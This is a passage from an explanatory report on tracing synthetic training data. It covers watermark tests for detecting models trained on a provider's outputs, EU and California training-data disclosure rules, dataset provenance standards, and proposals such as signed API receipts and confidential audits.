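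Copying causes another false signal. The text the provider feeds into the student is watermarked, so it contains extra green tokens. A student that repeats a phrase from that text will produce extra green tokens even if it never trained on the teacher's outputs. The tester therefore has to score each combination of a token and its preceding tokens only once, and skip any whose preceding tokens have already appeared in the input.

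Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that the test can fail badly unless both safeguards are used. They scored a million tokens from models that had never seen watermarked text, removing repeated combinations but not excluding copying from the prompt. The average p-value, the probability of a count at least that high by chance, was below 10⁻³⁰ when it should have been about 0.5. With both safeguards, it was 0.42.

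### How strong the trace is

Sander and colleagues had Llama 2 write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, mixed them with unwatermarked ones in different proportions, and trained the original 7-billion-parameter Llama on the result. The smallest share of watermarked data they could detect depended on what the tester had access to.

| Access to the student | Text available to the tester | Share detected | p-value |
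|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The replies it trained on | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Replies only | The replies it trained on | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | Other text from the teacher | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Replies only | Other text from the teacher | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

Firm A's 50,000 replies would be about five per cent of a mix like Tülu 3's. Because A published the dataset, the provider can download it and use the replies themselves in the test, which could then detect their trace even if they made up only one per cent of the mix. If A had kept the replies private and firm B had released only a chat service, the provider might have missed the trace.

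Common training methods weaken the trace. In a test on 10,000 choices, a memory-saving form of LoRA gave an average p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻³² for full fine-tuning. (LoRA made subliminal learning easier, however.) In another test, later training on human conversations raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still a clear result. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* had already reported in 2023 that student models could learn a watermark but lost it after fine-tuning on normal text.

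The watermark's design also affects how strong a trace it leaves in the student model. When the green list depended on the previous four tokens instead of one, readers with the key could detect the watermark in the original text about as easily, but the trace in the student almost disappeared. A watermark that works well for spotting AI-written essays can therefore be poor at identifying models trained on the provider's output.

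### What researchers have added since

Two 2025 papers made the test useful to people other than providers. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* puts the watermark in test questions, with a separate key for each benchmark, so that the benchmark's publisher can check whether a model trained on them. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* examines watermarking existing text by having a model reword it. Firm A could do this to its 50,000 replies and later test whether firm B had used them, without the provider's help. But rewording could change the values expressed in the replies, so A would have to check them again.

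*TextSeal* (2026) reports that three different watermarks passed to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student model trained with LoRA on a teacher model's written-out reasoning. The researchers excluded problems that the student could already solve, so it learned something new from the training. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a stand-in model to predict how a student will learn from each token, then adjusts the teacher's token choices to leave a stronger trace.

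Ratings can now carry a watermark, as text can. Earlier watermarks couldn't identify a hosted model that only judged replies, as GPT-4o did for Tülu 3's preference data, because the student never trained on the judge's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (October 2026) described hiding a pattern in a judge's numerical scores. Students that trained on those scores picked up detectable habits in how they phrased answers and solved problems. The mark remained after more training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it further.

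Watermarks are not secure against a developer who wants to remove them. Rawat and colleagues note that others have often weakened or removed them during training. One obvious method is to paraphrase or translate the replies with another model before training, which many firms do for ordinary reasons.

### Which hosted services watermark their text?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all watermark at least some text, but their coverage differs.

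| Provider | Text it watermarks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output from 19 listed Claude models, in its apps and API, worldwide |
| Google | Text in the Gemini app and, according to a forum post, the Gemini API |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API text only if the customer opts in |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also covers Claude models bought through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the settings that control how random the replies are, as developers often do to get more varied data.

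Google DeepMind (2024) announced SynthID watermarking for text in the Gemini app in May of that year. The evidence that API text is also watermarked is weaker. It comes from a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, where a reply corrects an earlier one that said API text was not watermarked.

OpenAI began watermarking text later. In October, its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that the rollout to ChatGPT and Codex was due over the following weeks. The watermark is optional in the API, and the customers that matter most here, firms that plan to break OpenAI's terms, would have no reason to opt in.

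Watermarking new outputs does not help identify which model produced older data. Public datasets still contain Claude's replies from 2024 and GPT-4's from 2023, and providers cannot add a watermark to copies that other people hold.

Most published error rates are for passages of text, not for student models trained on them. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 per cent of watermarked 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked ones, but only 17 per cent after someone changes a quarter of the words. The lower rate is little use for a single essay but enough for a dataset of 50,000 such passages, where the detector would flag about 8,500, compared with about 500 if none were watermarked.

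Claude's watermark may be harder to detect in a student model. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID, which changes only the source of the random numbers used to choose between suitable words. The 2023 work on learnability found that students need much more data to learn watermarks that distort the text so little. The watermark is also sparse in code and factual passages, where few words are suitable. It should be stronger in replies about politics and personal problems, which allow more choice of words, except in formulaic refusals.

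Most outsiders can't run the strongest test because it needs the key. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers. If the detector accepts only finished text, its users can check a student model's output but can't score the model's token predictions against the key. Sander and colleagues found that running an ordinary detector on a student's output was ineffective because the trace is so faint.

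### A match is not a breach

If the provider tests firm B's chatbot, removes the repeats and gets a z-score of 4.6, firm B very probably trained on text with the provider's watermark. Firm B may have collected that text through its own account, downloaded it in firm A's file or gathered it from web pages. The text may also have been in work by human writers who used the hosted model for translation. Anthropic confirms that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, since Claude chooses every word.

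The training text may have come from another student model. A student that learns a watermark well enough can write text that carries it, so a third model trained on that text could test positive without training on any of the original teacher's output. Someone could also imitate the watermark deliberately, to make it look as if the teacher had written something harmful.

Only some of these routes involve a breach of contract. Firm B may have no contract with the provider, and firm A may have had written permission or generated the data under older terms. Anthropic's watermark does not identify the customer, so the provider would need its account records to show who requested the replies.

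Firm C doesn't need to prove a breach, but a watermark match would show only that Claude was probably involved. Firm C would still have to find out which Claude model wrote the replies and what firm A's system prompt had asked for, because the slant could have come from either.

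## What must developers disclose by law?

Before paying for statistical tests, firm C can look for a published record, because the EU and California now require developers to describe their training data publicly. Under the EU rule, developers of general-purpose models must name any models on the market that they used to generate training data. California's law requires developers only to state whether they used synthetic data generation. Neither law requires developers to publish the instructions used to generate the data, and the EU rule requires so little detail about public datasets that firm B could probably leave the hosted model out of its summary.

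### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content, even if the company gives the weights away under a free licence. The Act calls these companies "providers", whether or not they host the model. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning.

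The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which generated much of the data for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Commission's AI Office can now demand corrections, and a company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office is investigating compliance, according to *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), a running tally by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin.

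### The synthetic data fields

Section 2.5 of the form covers data that the developer, or someone working for it, created to train the model directly on another model's outputs. The Commission's examples are distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning, so a hosted model that only rated replies belongs there too.

| Field | What the developer must enter | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
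| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes or no | The amount |
| Modality | Text, image, video, audio or other | The subject matter |
| General-purpose models on the market that generated the data | Each model's name, and a link to that model's own summary if one exists | Prompts, settings and filters |
| Other models, including the developer's own unreleased ones | Information about them, sometimes including a general description of their training data | Prompts, settings and filters |
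| Additional comments | Nothing | Everything |

Without the fourth field, a developer could train an unreleased model on pirated novels, use that model to generate training data for its public one, and report only synthetic text. The developer must describe the unreleased model's training data if it knows what the data was, but only in as much detail as is needed to let people exercise their rights or to prevent this kind of evasion.

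To protect trade secrets, the European Commission limited the section mostly to names. It said it wanted the names because information about distillation may help companies understand how others have used their models. OpenAI or Anthropic, for example, could learn from a rival's summary that the rival had trained on their outputs.

One of the two exclusions in Section 2.5 covers the use of AI to clean or enrich data, such as writing descriptions of images. A developer might argue that having a hosted model reword 50,000 replies is cleaning, but Gisler and colleagues found that even faithful paraphrases can pass on a preference.

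The other exclusion is for public datasets that a third party compiled, which go in section 2.1. There, the developer must name and link only "large" datasets, meaning those that exceed 3 per cent of all the public data of that modality it used for training. A general description is enough for smaller ones. That description could mention that the content is synthetic, but the form has no field for the teacher model's name.

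### How good are the published summaries?

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI as of January 2026. It assessed four summaries from smaller organisations and a Microsoft document that resembled the form but did not claim to be a summary.

The researchers divided the form into 242 questions and scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, multiplied by a weight for importance. The main questions about which models generated synthetic data have a weight of 12, compared with 25 for those about the list of crawled websites. The weighted scores produce percentages for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it). One researcher scored each document and another checked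 the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this doesn't show whether two people scoring separately would have agreed.

These are the results for synthetic data, which the study scored together with the form's "other sources" section.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 100% | 100% |
| Apertus family | Swiss AI Initiative | 100% | Not applicable |
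| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 100% | Not applicable |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 60% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 9% | 0% |

Hugging Face lost marks because it left out the field for marketed models and put that information in the next field. The full marks for Apertus and Bria are less meaningful than they seem, because Blankvoort and colleagues drop questions that don't apply, which leaves almost no questions to mark when a developer answers "no" to synthetic data. A developer can also truthfully answer "no" after training on public synthetic datasets, since those belong in section 2.1.

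The large developers mostly published their summaries around the start of enforcement. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries, which typically earned a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab has now counted 80 and lists 46 models that seem to lack a required summary, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of the six Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September, only DeepSeek and MiniMax have summaries among the 80.

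OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, three months after the model reached the EU market, although developers should publish by the day of release. OpenAI says it used its own general-purpose models as teachers, "including GPT-5.4", the only one it names. It adds that "specialized internal and third-party models" may have generated examples for instruction following, safety and other purposes, but doesn't identify them. Beyond the word "safety", the summary doesn't describe the behaviour OpenAI wanted from this data.

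Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does not name any teacher model. Its field for marketed models lists only types: speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) points out this omission and gives the section 51 per cent for transparency and 41 per cent for usefulness.

In *Minimax M3*, the AI Accountability Lab gave MiniMax, one of the laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation, 93 and 100 per cent for the same section. These marks show that MiniMax filled in the fields well, but the evaluators can't confirm that its answers are true because they don't have the training data. Anthropic's list of model types received full marks for correctness.

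### What business customers and regulators receive

Firm C may be entitled to more information than the public. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires a model's developer to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products. Under Annex XII, this documentation must include the type and provenance of the training data and how the developer curated it. "Provenance" could reasonably cover the name of a teacher model, though the annex doesn't mention synthetic data.

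Developers must also keep a more detailed file, which the AI Office can request. Under Annex XI, it covers how they obtained and selected data, their main design choices, and what the model is designed to optimise for. This file is the closest thing the Act requires to a record of intended values, but it isn't public. Developers who release open-weight models under free licences are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. If firm B released its chatbot that way, C would have only the public summary.

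The Act presumes systemic risk, which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks, when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in that total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. For firm A's replies, the amount is trivial. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If the replies average 500 tokens and the teacher uses a trillion parameters per token, the run takes about

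50,000 × 500 × 2 × 10¹² = 5 × 10¹⁹ operations

or one part in 200,000 of the threshold. A teacher of that size would have to write five trillion tokens to reach the threshold by generation alone.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop or substantially modify a generative AI system available to the public in California. They must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to the court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the datasets' sources or owners, how the data serves the system's intended purpose, and what cleaning the developer did.

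The developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data generation. It may explain why it needed the data but doesn't have to, and it isn't required to identify the model that produced the data. Even the yes-or-no answer leaves some room for argument, because the statute defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data that shares some of its statistical characteristics. This describes firm A's extra questions, which imitate its seed prompts, better than it describes the replies. A developer could try to answer "no" on that basis, though the argument fits badly with the law's purpose.

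PYMNTS reported in January 2026, in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*, that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without details about particular datasets. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, suspected from the formatting that Claude had written Anthropic's document. Formatting is weak evidence of that, and a disclosure written by a model could still be accurate.

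xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", in a complaint quoted by Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its constitutional claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He didn't hold that the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out, only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win.

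xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so xAI must comply for now. California told the court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state on the ground that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems.

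xAI has published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and a voice model. Any facts it disclosed there would be hard to defend as secrets in California, though the two laws cover different details and the free-speech claim doesn't depend on secrecy.

### China's disclosure to regulators

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to explain the source, scale, type and labelling rules of their training data to the authorities on request. The measures don't single out synthetic data, but these terms are broad enough to include it. If a hosted model rated replies for the training data, its scoring instructions would arguably count as labelling rules. Officials could then request those instructions, which the public has no corresponding right to see, and get a fairly direct view of the values the developer wanted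 the model to have.

### Who must disclose the 50,000 replies?

The table shows what each party would have to publish about the replies if firm B offered its chatbot in both the EU and California.

| Party | EU public summary | California |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model's provider | Nothing about customers' outputs | Nothing about customers' outputs |
| Firm A | Nothing | Nothing |
| Firm B | Probably a general description of public datasets | A high-level summary, including whether it used synthetic data generation |
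| Firm C | Nothing | Nothing, unless it counts as a developer |

Firm A has no duty under either law because it published a dataset but didn't train a model, yet it is the only party sure to know the system prompt. The hosted model's provider describes the data that went into its own model, not what customers do with the outputs. Firm C might count as a developer under California's law if it fine-tuned the chatbot enough to change how it performs.

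What Firm B must disclose in the EU depends on how it built the chatbot. At 500 tokens each, the replies come to 25 million tokens. If B trained the model from scratch, they would exceed 3 per cent of the public text it used only if that text totalled less than about 830 million tokens, and training from scratch normally takes trillions. B could therefore describe the file as part of "other multilingual text, including synthetic data" without naming the dataset or the teacher.

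If B instead fine-tuned somebody else's model, it would probably not have to publish a summary. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm generally counts as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Any summary B did have to publish would cover only the data it added, and the replies might well exceed 3 per cent of that. The dataset's name is most likely to appear if B first released its own base model in the EU and then published a separate summary for the chatbot, covering only the later training.

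B would have to name the hosted model if it had commissioned the replies from A, because data that a contractor makes for a developer belongs in section 2.5. B's disclosure for the same 50,000 replies therefore depends on whether it ordered or downloaded them.

Naming the teacher model doesn't reveal what values the data was meant to teach. Suppose B commissions two datasets from A, both written by GPT-4o, and trains a separate chatbot on each. In the system prompt for the first dataset, A asks for a neutral account of each party's position. In the system prompt for the second, A tells the model to present one party's policies as common sense. The correct entry in section 2.5 is "yes, text, GPT-4o" for both datasets.

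## What would a provenance standard for synthetic data record?

To distinguish those two datasets, a record would need to include the system prompt and, ideally, the written policy behind it. It would also include other facts that a dataset card can omit, such as the teacher's exact version and the provider's terms. Existing standards have room for most of these facts, but mostly as optional fields or free text. Because the publisher writes its own record, outsiders can confirm only part of it without help from the provider or an auditor.

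### What existing standards can express

PROV, from the web's main standards body, W3C, is the oldest and most general of these standards. W3C's *PROV-DM* defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities that helped produce something. Firm A could record that its dataset (an "entity") came from a generation run (an "activity") that used a system prompt (another entity), and name itself and the hosted model as the "agents". W3C's working group finished in 2013, and the standard has stayed stable since. Dublin Core lists scientific workflow systems such as Apache Taverna among PROV's users. PROV has no terms of its own for refusals, sampling settings or contracts, so two publishers could describe the same run in ways that software couldn't compare.

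Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, uses PROV's vocabulary. In February, MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind Croissant, announced version 1.1, which adds fuller provenance and usage policies that software can read. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) shows how to attach provenance to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One example attributes a column of labels to a program called "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2". Someone who merged firm A's replies with ten other datasets could therefore keep the teacher's name beside each reply.

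Croissant requires only basic entries, such as name, licence, creator and publication date. MLCommons only recommends recording provenance. A hosting site can generate a Croissant file from an existing dataset card, which makes adoption easy, but the file won't name the teacher model if the card doesn't.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, already required a Croissant metadata file with every submission to its datasets track. In 2026 it added entries from Croissant's responsible-AI vocabulary, which cover limitations, biases and intended use. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, warn that the conference will flag submissions that lack these entries. In its advice on the bias entry, NeurIPS asks for specifics, such as which countries the annotators came from, and says that synthetic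 datasets need particular care. The bias entry comes close to recording embedded values, but a publisher can describe an unwanted bias without saying what values it wanted the replies to have.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, is a format for listing the components of a piece of software and their licences. It now has profiles, or sets of fields, for datasets and AI models. The profile in SPDX's *Dataset* covers a dataset's preparation, characteristics and access methods. It requires a declared licence, which the publisher states, and a concluded licence, which the record's author believes applies. A record for the Tamil translation of Alpaca could list GPL-3.0 as the declared licence and Alpaca's non-commercial licence as the concluded one. But a provider's terms are a contract with its customer, so they don't fit naturally in either licence field. The types in SPDX's *DatasetType*, such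 as audio, image and graph, describe the form of the data and don't show whether a model wrote it.

In January, SPDX (2026) released a version 3.1 candidate for testing only. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes plans for a second candidate and added information on provenance and regulation. SPDX's dataset and AI profiles also appear in a draft international standard from ISO. Software vendors already use SPDX, and developers keep writing tools for it. In October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced Pitloom, which reads AI model files and writes SPDX records from them. A tool like this can't recover firm A's system prompt, because the model file doesn't contain it.

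The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, had experts from 19 companies write eight standards for labelling datasets. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, they include the generation date, the generation method, and intended use and restrictions. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes a test of the standards that included data for alignment and for synthetic data generation. IBM reported that its staff cleared datasets for use faster, but it gave no figures and said other changes had contributed. It also recommended making the intended-use field mandatory.

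A committee at OASIS, a standards body, has been turning these standards into a formal specification since January 2025. OASIS's *Call for Participation* lists Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat among the companies that proposed the committee. The committee's draft passed with votes from six of its eight voting members, according to *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (Bobbitt, 2026). Those six work for Cisco, IBM and Blue Street Data, a data company, and none of them works for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Public review of the draft ended on 12 June, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

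*How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, a talk by the committee's co-chair, lists the main fields, which cover source, lineage, dates, method, rights and intended use. The list has no separate entry for prompts, sampling settings or intended values, though the draft itself may go into more detail. Firm A could record its prompt under "method", but it could also write only "API calls to a language model".

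C2PA, a coalition that works mainly on photographs and video, specifies a digitally signed record, called a manifest, that lets a reader detect later changes to a file or to the record itself. OpenAI and Adobe attach these manifests to images their models generate. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) added a way to embed manifests in unstructured text. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how to record an AI "generation recipe", with text prompts as ingredients. Recording the system prompt as an ingredient is better than putting it in a free-text field.

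For datasets, C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests a manifest in a separate file that lists a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each data file. Firm A could sign an SPDX record the same way, so it wouldn't have to choose between the two formats. The guidance also describes an entry that a model's provider could use to forbid others to train on the model's outputs. C2PA removed that entry from its main specification in January 2024, so the specification no longer has an obvious place for a competing-model clause. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses, including legal evidence. Those uses would include evidence in a dispute over whether firm A broke its contract.

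### Recording generation before tracing effects

A proposal from October 2026 comes closer to what firm C needs. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, argue that nobody can properly trace a model's behaviour to its synthetic data without first knowing how each item came about. They write the path as

z → x → m → r → b

In the invented case, z is the question and instructions firm A sent, x is a reply, m is the fixed list of replies firm B used, r is B's training run, and b is a slanted answer from the chatbot.

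Chang and Zhu show why a missing link matters. Suppose the hosted model wrote a reply to A's question about immigration. Now suppose instead that it wrote the same reply to a different question, and somebody later attached A's question as a label. If the record doesn't identify the question that generated the reply, both cases leave identical files, and no later analysis can tell which one happened. The proposal therefore gives each link a type, such as "generated-from", "selected-into" or "trained-on".

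Even a complete path doesn't prove that the question caused the slant. Proving that would require changing the data and training again, as Conmy did by replacing the answers to 660 prompts about China. An experimenter can use the record to find which replies to change.

Chang and Zhu tested the idea on their own data, synthetic Japanese speech about handing patients over between carers. All 113 clips they reviewed had linked audio, transcripts, notes and checklists, but they still couldn't establish exactly what had generated each clip. They had recorded models under general names that can refer to different versions over time. They hadn't noted which speech software and which version of their own code produced each clip, and one checking prompt had no version number. Text data probably has the same gaps, although this evidence comes from one small project. Both researchers work for the company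 that made the data and may charge for access to it, so they have some interest in persuading people that good records add value.

Most of their minimum record carries over to text. Firm A has no use for the voice and speech-recognition entries, but it could keep the rest:

- a hash of each item
- the seed question and the rule for selecting it
- the versions of the model, prompt and code, and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness)
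- each item's status before and after filtering
- the fixed dataset version that contains it

They also insist on recording who or what produced each quality label. In their data, an automatic alert, a deliberately planted error and a human correction mean different things. In preference data for a chatbot, an honesty score of 4 from a hosted model also needs a different label from a 4 given by a person, because the model's score may reflect its provider's values.

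The first version of their dataset had 221 clips made from 32 scenarios, and another of their rules was to keep all clips from a scenario in the same set, either training or test. Firm B should do the same with rewordings of one question. Otherwise, if it found a slant on its test questions, it might be unable to tell whether the chatbot had learned a general disposition or memorised particular answers.

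The minimum record has no entry for the provider's terms or for the values a publisher intended. Firm A also couldn't complete it alone, because only firm B knows which replies went into the training run.

### A sample record

The following format is a suggestion and not part of any standard. All the details are invented, including the model.

| Entry | What firm A writes | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
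| File | Hash of the 50,000 replies | Anyone with the file |
| Teacher | ExampleChat 4, version of 2 March 2026, through the API | The provider |
| Dates of generation | 9 to 11 March 2026 | The provider |
| System prompt | Full text, asking for a neutral account of each party's position | The provider, if it kept the requests |
| Written principles | Four-page policy, version 3 | Anyone can read it, but nobody can prove that A followed it |
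| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95 | The provider |
| Filters and rejections | 12,500 of 62,500 replies rejected (20%) and replaced: 7,000 refusals, 3,500 near-duplicates, 2,000 that named the model | An auditor with the rejected replies |
| Human review | Two people read 500 random replies and marked 15 as slanted | An auditor, in part |
| Terms in force | Copy of the provider's terms of 1 January 2026 | Anyone, unless A had a private agreement |
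| Parent datasets | 18,000 questions from a named public set; the hosted model wrote the other 32,000 | Anyone, for the public questions |
| Known slants | 2,500 of the 4,000 questions on immigration concern crime | Anyone can test this, but not whether the list is complete |

The reasons for rejection matter as much as the rate. Firm A made the dataset less cautious than the teacher by removing 7,000 refusals. A user who knew only that 20 per cent had been rejected might assume that A had removed errors.

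Only the provider can directly confirm the teacher, dates, prompt and settings, which are among the entries firm C would most want to trust. Outsiders have weaker checks. A watermark test might show that the provider's models wrote the text, but not which version. Someone could also send the published prompt to the same model and compare the replies, if the provider still offers that version.

Firm A should also give each reply a short identifier that points to the full record, stored as a column in the dataset. A column is more likely to survive a merge than a separate file, which is easy to lose when someone copies only the data.

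### Signed receipts

If firm A signs the record, readers can tell that nobody has changed it since, but A may have written something false. It could use a cheap model and claim that a famous one wrote the replies. To guard against this, the model's provider would have to sign as well, preferably when the model generates the replies.

One way to do this, again only a suggestion, is for the API to return a signed receipt with each reply:

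receipt = Sign( H(reply), H(prompt + s), model version, settings, time, n )

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes completely if the text changes. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. To check a published reply, a reader hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the receipt.

The receipt contains a hash of the prompt combined with s, a long random string that only firm A and the provider know. Including the prompt itself would expose it to everyone, and if the prompt were hashed alone, someone could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and look for a match. The number n counts the replies in A's project. If A published 50,000 receipts from a series that ran to 62,500, readers could see that 12,500 were missing, although not why. A could still hide other discarded replies by generating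 them in a different project.

Receipts have practical limits. If A corrects a comma, the reply no longer matches its hash, so A would have to keep the original and record the edit. A translation wouldn't match either. A receipt also certifies whatever the provider sent. If a provider secretly made its replies worse for suspected distillers, as the American agencies recommended in September, its receipts would certify the worse replies unless the receipts recorded the change.

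At 200 bytes each, 50,000 receipts take up 10 megabytes, so storage isn't an obstacle. But providers and customers might not want them. A provider would be committing itself to an exact model version, and a customer who was breaking the terms would throw the receipts away, because publishing them would provide signed proof of the breach. Receipts would be most useful to publishers who have permission and want to prove where their data came from. They wouldn't help with data that already exists.

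### Keeping prompts private

A publisher may have good reasons for withholding a prompt. It might have spent months refining its system prompt and regard it as a trade secret. Seed questions taken from real conversations may contain personal details.

A could publish a salted hash of the system prompt, made with a random string as in the receipt. This would stop A from later passing off a different prompt as the one it used. But the hash wouldn't help firm C find the cause of the slant, because it reveals nothing about the prompt's contents. C2PA's rules for redacting parts of a signed record have the same limitation, since readers can trust the remaining parts but can't see what was removed.

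Confidential deposit would be more informative. Under this suggestion, A would give an independent auditor the prompt, the filter code and all 62,500 replies, including the rejected ones. The auditor would publish a short statement, for example that the prompt asks for neutrality and that the filters removed 7,000 refusals. It could check a random sample of the replies. If a share p of the entries is false, a sample of k replies contains at least one false entry with probability of about

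1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Deposit protects secrets better than it detects fraud. If 1 per cent of entries are false, checking 300 replies gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but the auditor also has to recognise it. Without signed receipts or the provider's help, the auditor could only compare A's claims with A's own logs, which A could have forged.

The case for secrecy is also weaker for alignment data than for most business data. If a prompt tells a model how to discuss political parties, people who use the resulting chatbot have a strong interest in reading it. A could publish the instructions about values and deposit the rest, such as its methods for getting varied questions. The two will sometimes overlap, since a list of example topics can also shape the model's politics.

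### What it costs small publishers

The script that calls the API already has the model name, time, prompt and settings, so saving them takes almost no extra time or money. Human review, legal advice and audits take much more. IBM tested the Data & Trust Alliance's standards using an existing data governance programme and specialist staff, which a three-person team doesn't have.

Simpler options include NeurIPS's online editor and checker for its required entries, and the UK Data Service's *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections*. The standard includes the date of generation, a responsible contact, the sources and any earlier models that informed the work. It also calls for the word "synthetic" in the title, which takes little effort and might remain on some copies.

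A reasonable compromise would be to expect the automatic entries from everyone and an audit only for large datasets or those meant to shape political or safety behaviour. If every dataset needed an audit, some small publishers would probably stop releasing data, and developers would depend more on large companies' datasets.

### Safe harbours for honest disclosure

Filling in even a free and simple form truthfully can expose a publisher to a contract claim. One possible remedy is a safe harbour for publishers who disclose honestly, though whether it would work depends on the details.

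To protect firm A, a provider would have to promise not to bring any claim over the dataset, and probably not to close A's account either. A promise only not to use A's record as evidence would be too narrow, because the provider could use the account and dates in the record to find the same proof in its own logs.

Providers would object that a promise this broad lets a rival distil their models, publish an accurate record and escape the consequences. They could limit the promise to publishers who used their real identity, gave a complete record and didn't make the data for a competing model, whether their own or a client's. Firm A would qualify if it had acted independently, but the operators of 24,000 fraudulent accounts would not. A publisher would lose the protection if its record turned out to be false, so it would have a reason to keep receipts or pay for an audit.

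The provider would still give something up, because firm B could download the dataset and train a competing model on it. But the provider already has little chance of stopping B under current law. Legislators who require developers to name their teacher models could write the protection into the same law, so that it wouldn't depend on each provider's consent.

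## Who is responsible for the values in the data?

People could disagree about who should be held responsible for the slant in firm C's chatbot, even with a complete record of what each party did to the 50,000 replies. The providers' contracts put nearly all the risk on the customer. Liability law mainly compensates people for injury and property damage, which a political slant rarely causes.

Firm B usually bears the most moral responsibility, because it chose the data and could test the chatbot before releasing it. Firm A is responsible for its instructions and for what it told users of the dataset. The provider still bears some responsibility for dispositions it knew about, even if its terms forbade the use.

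### How the contracts divide the risk

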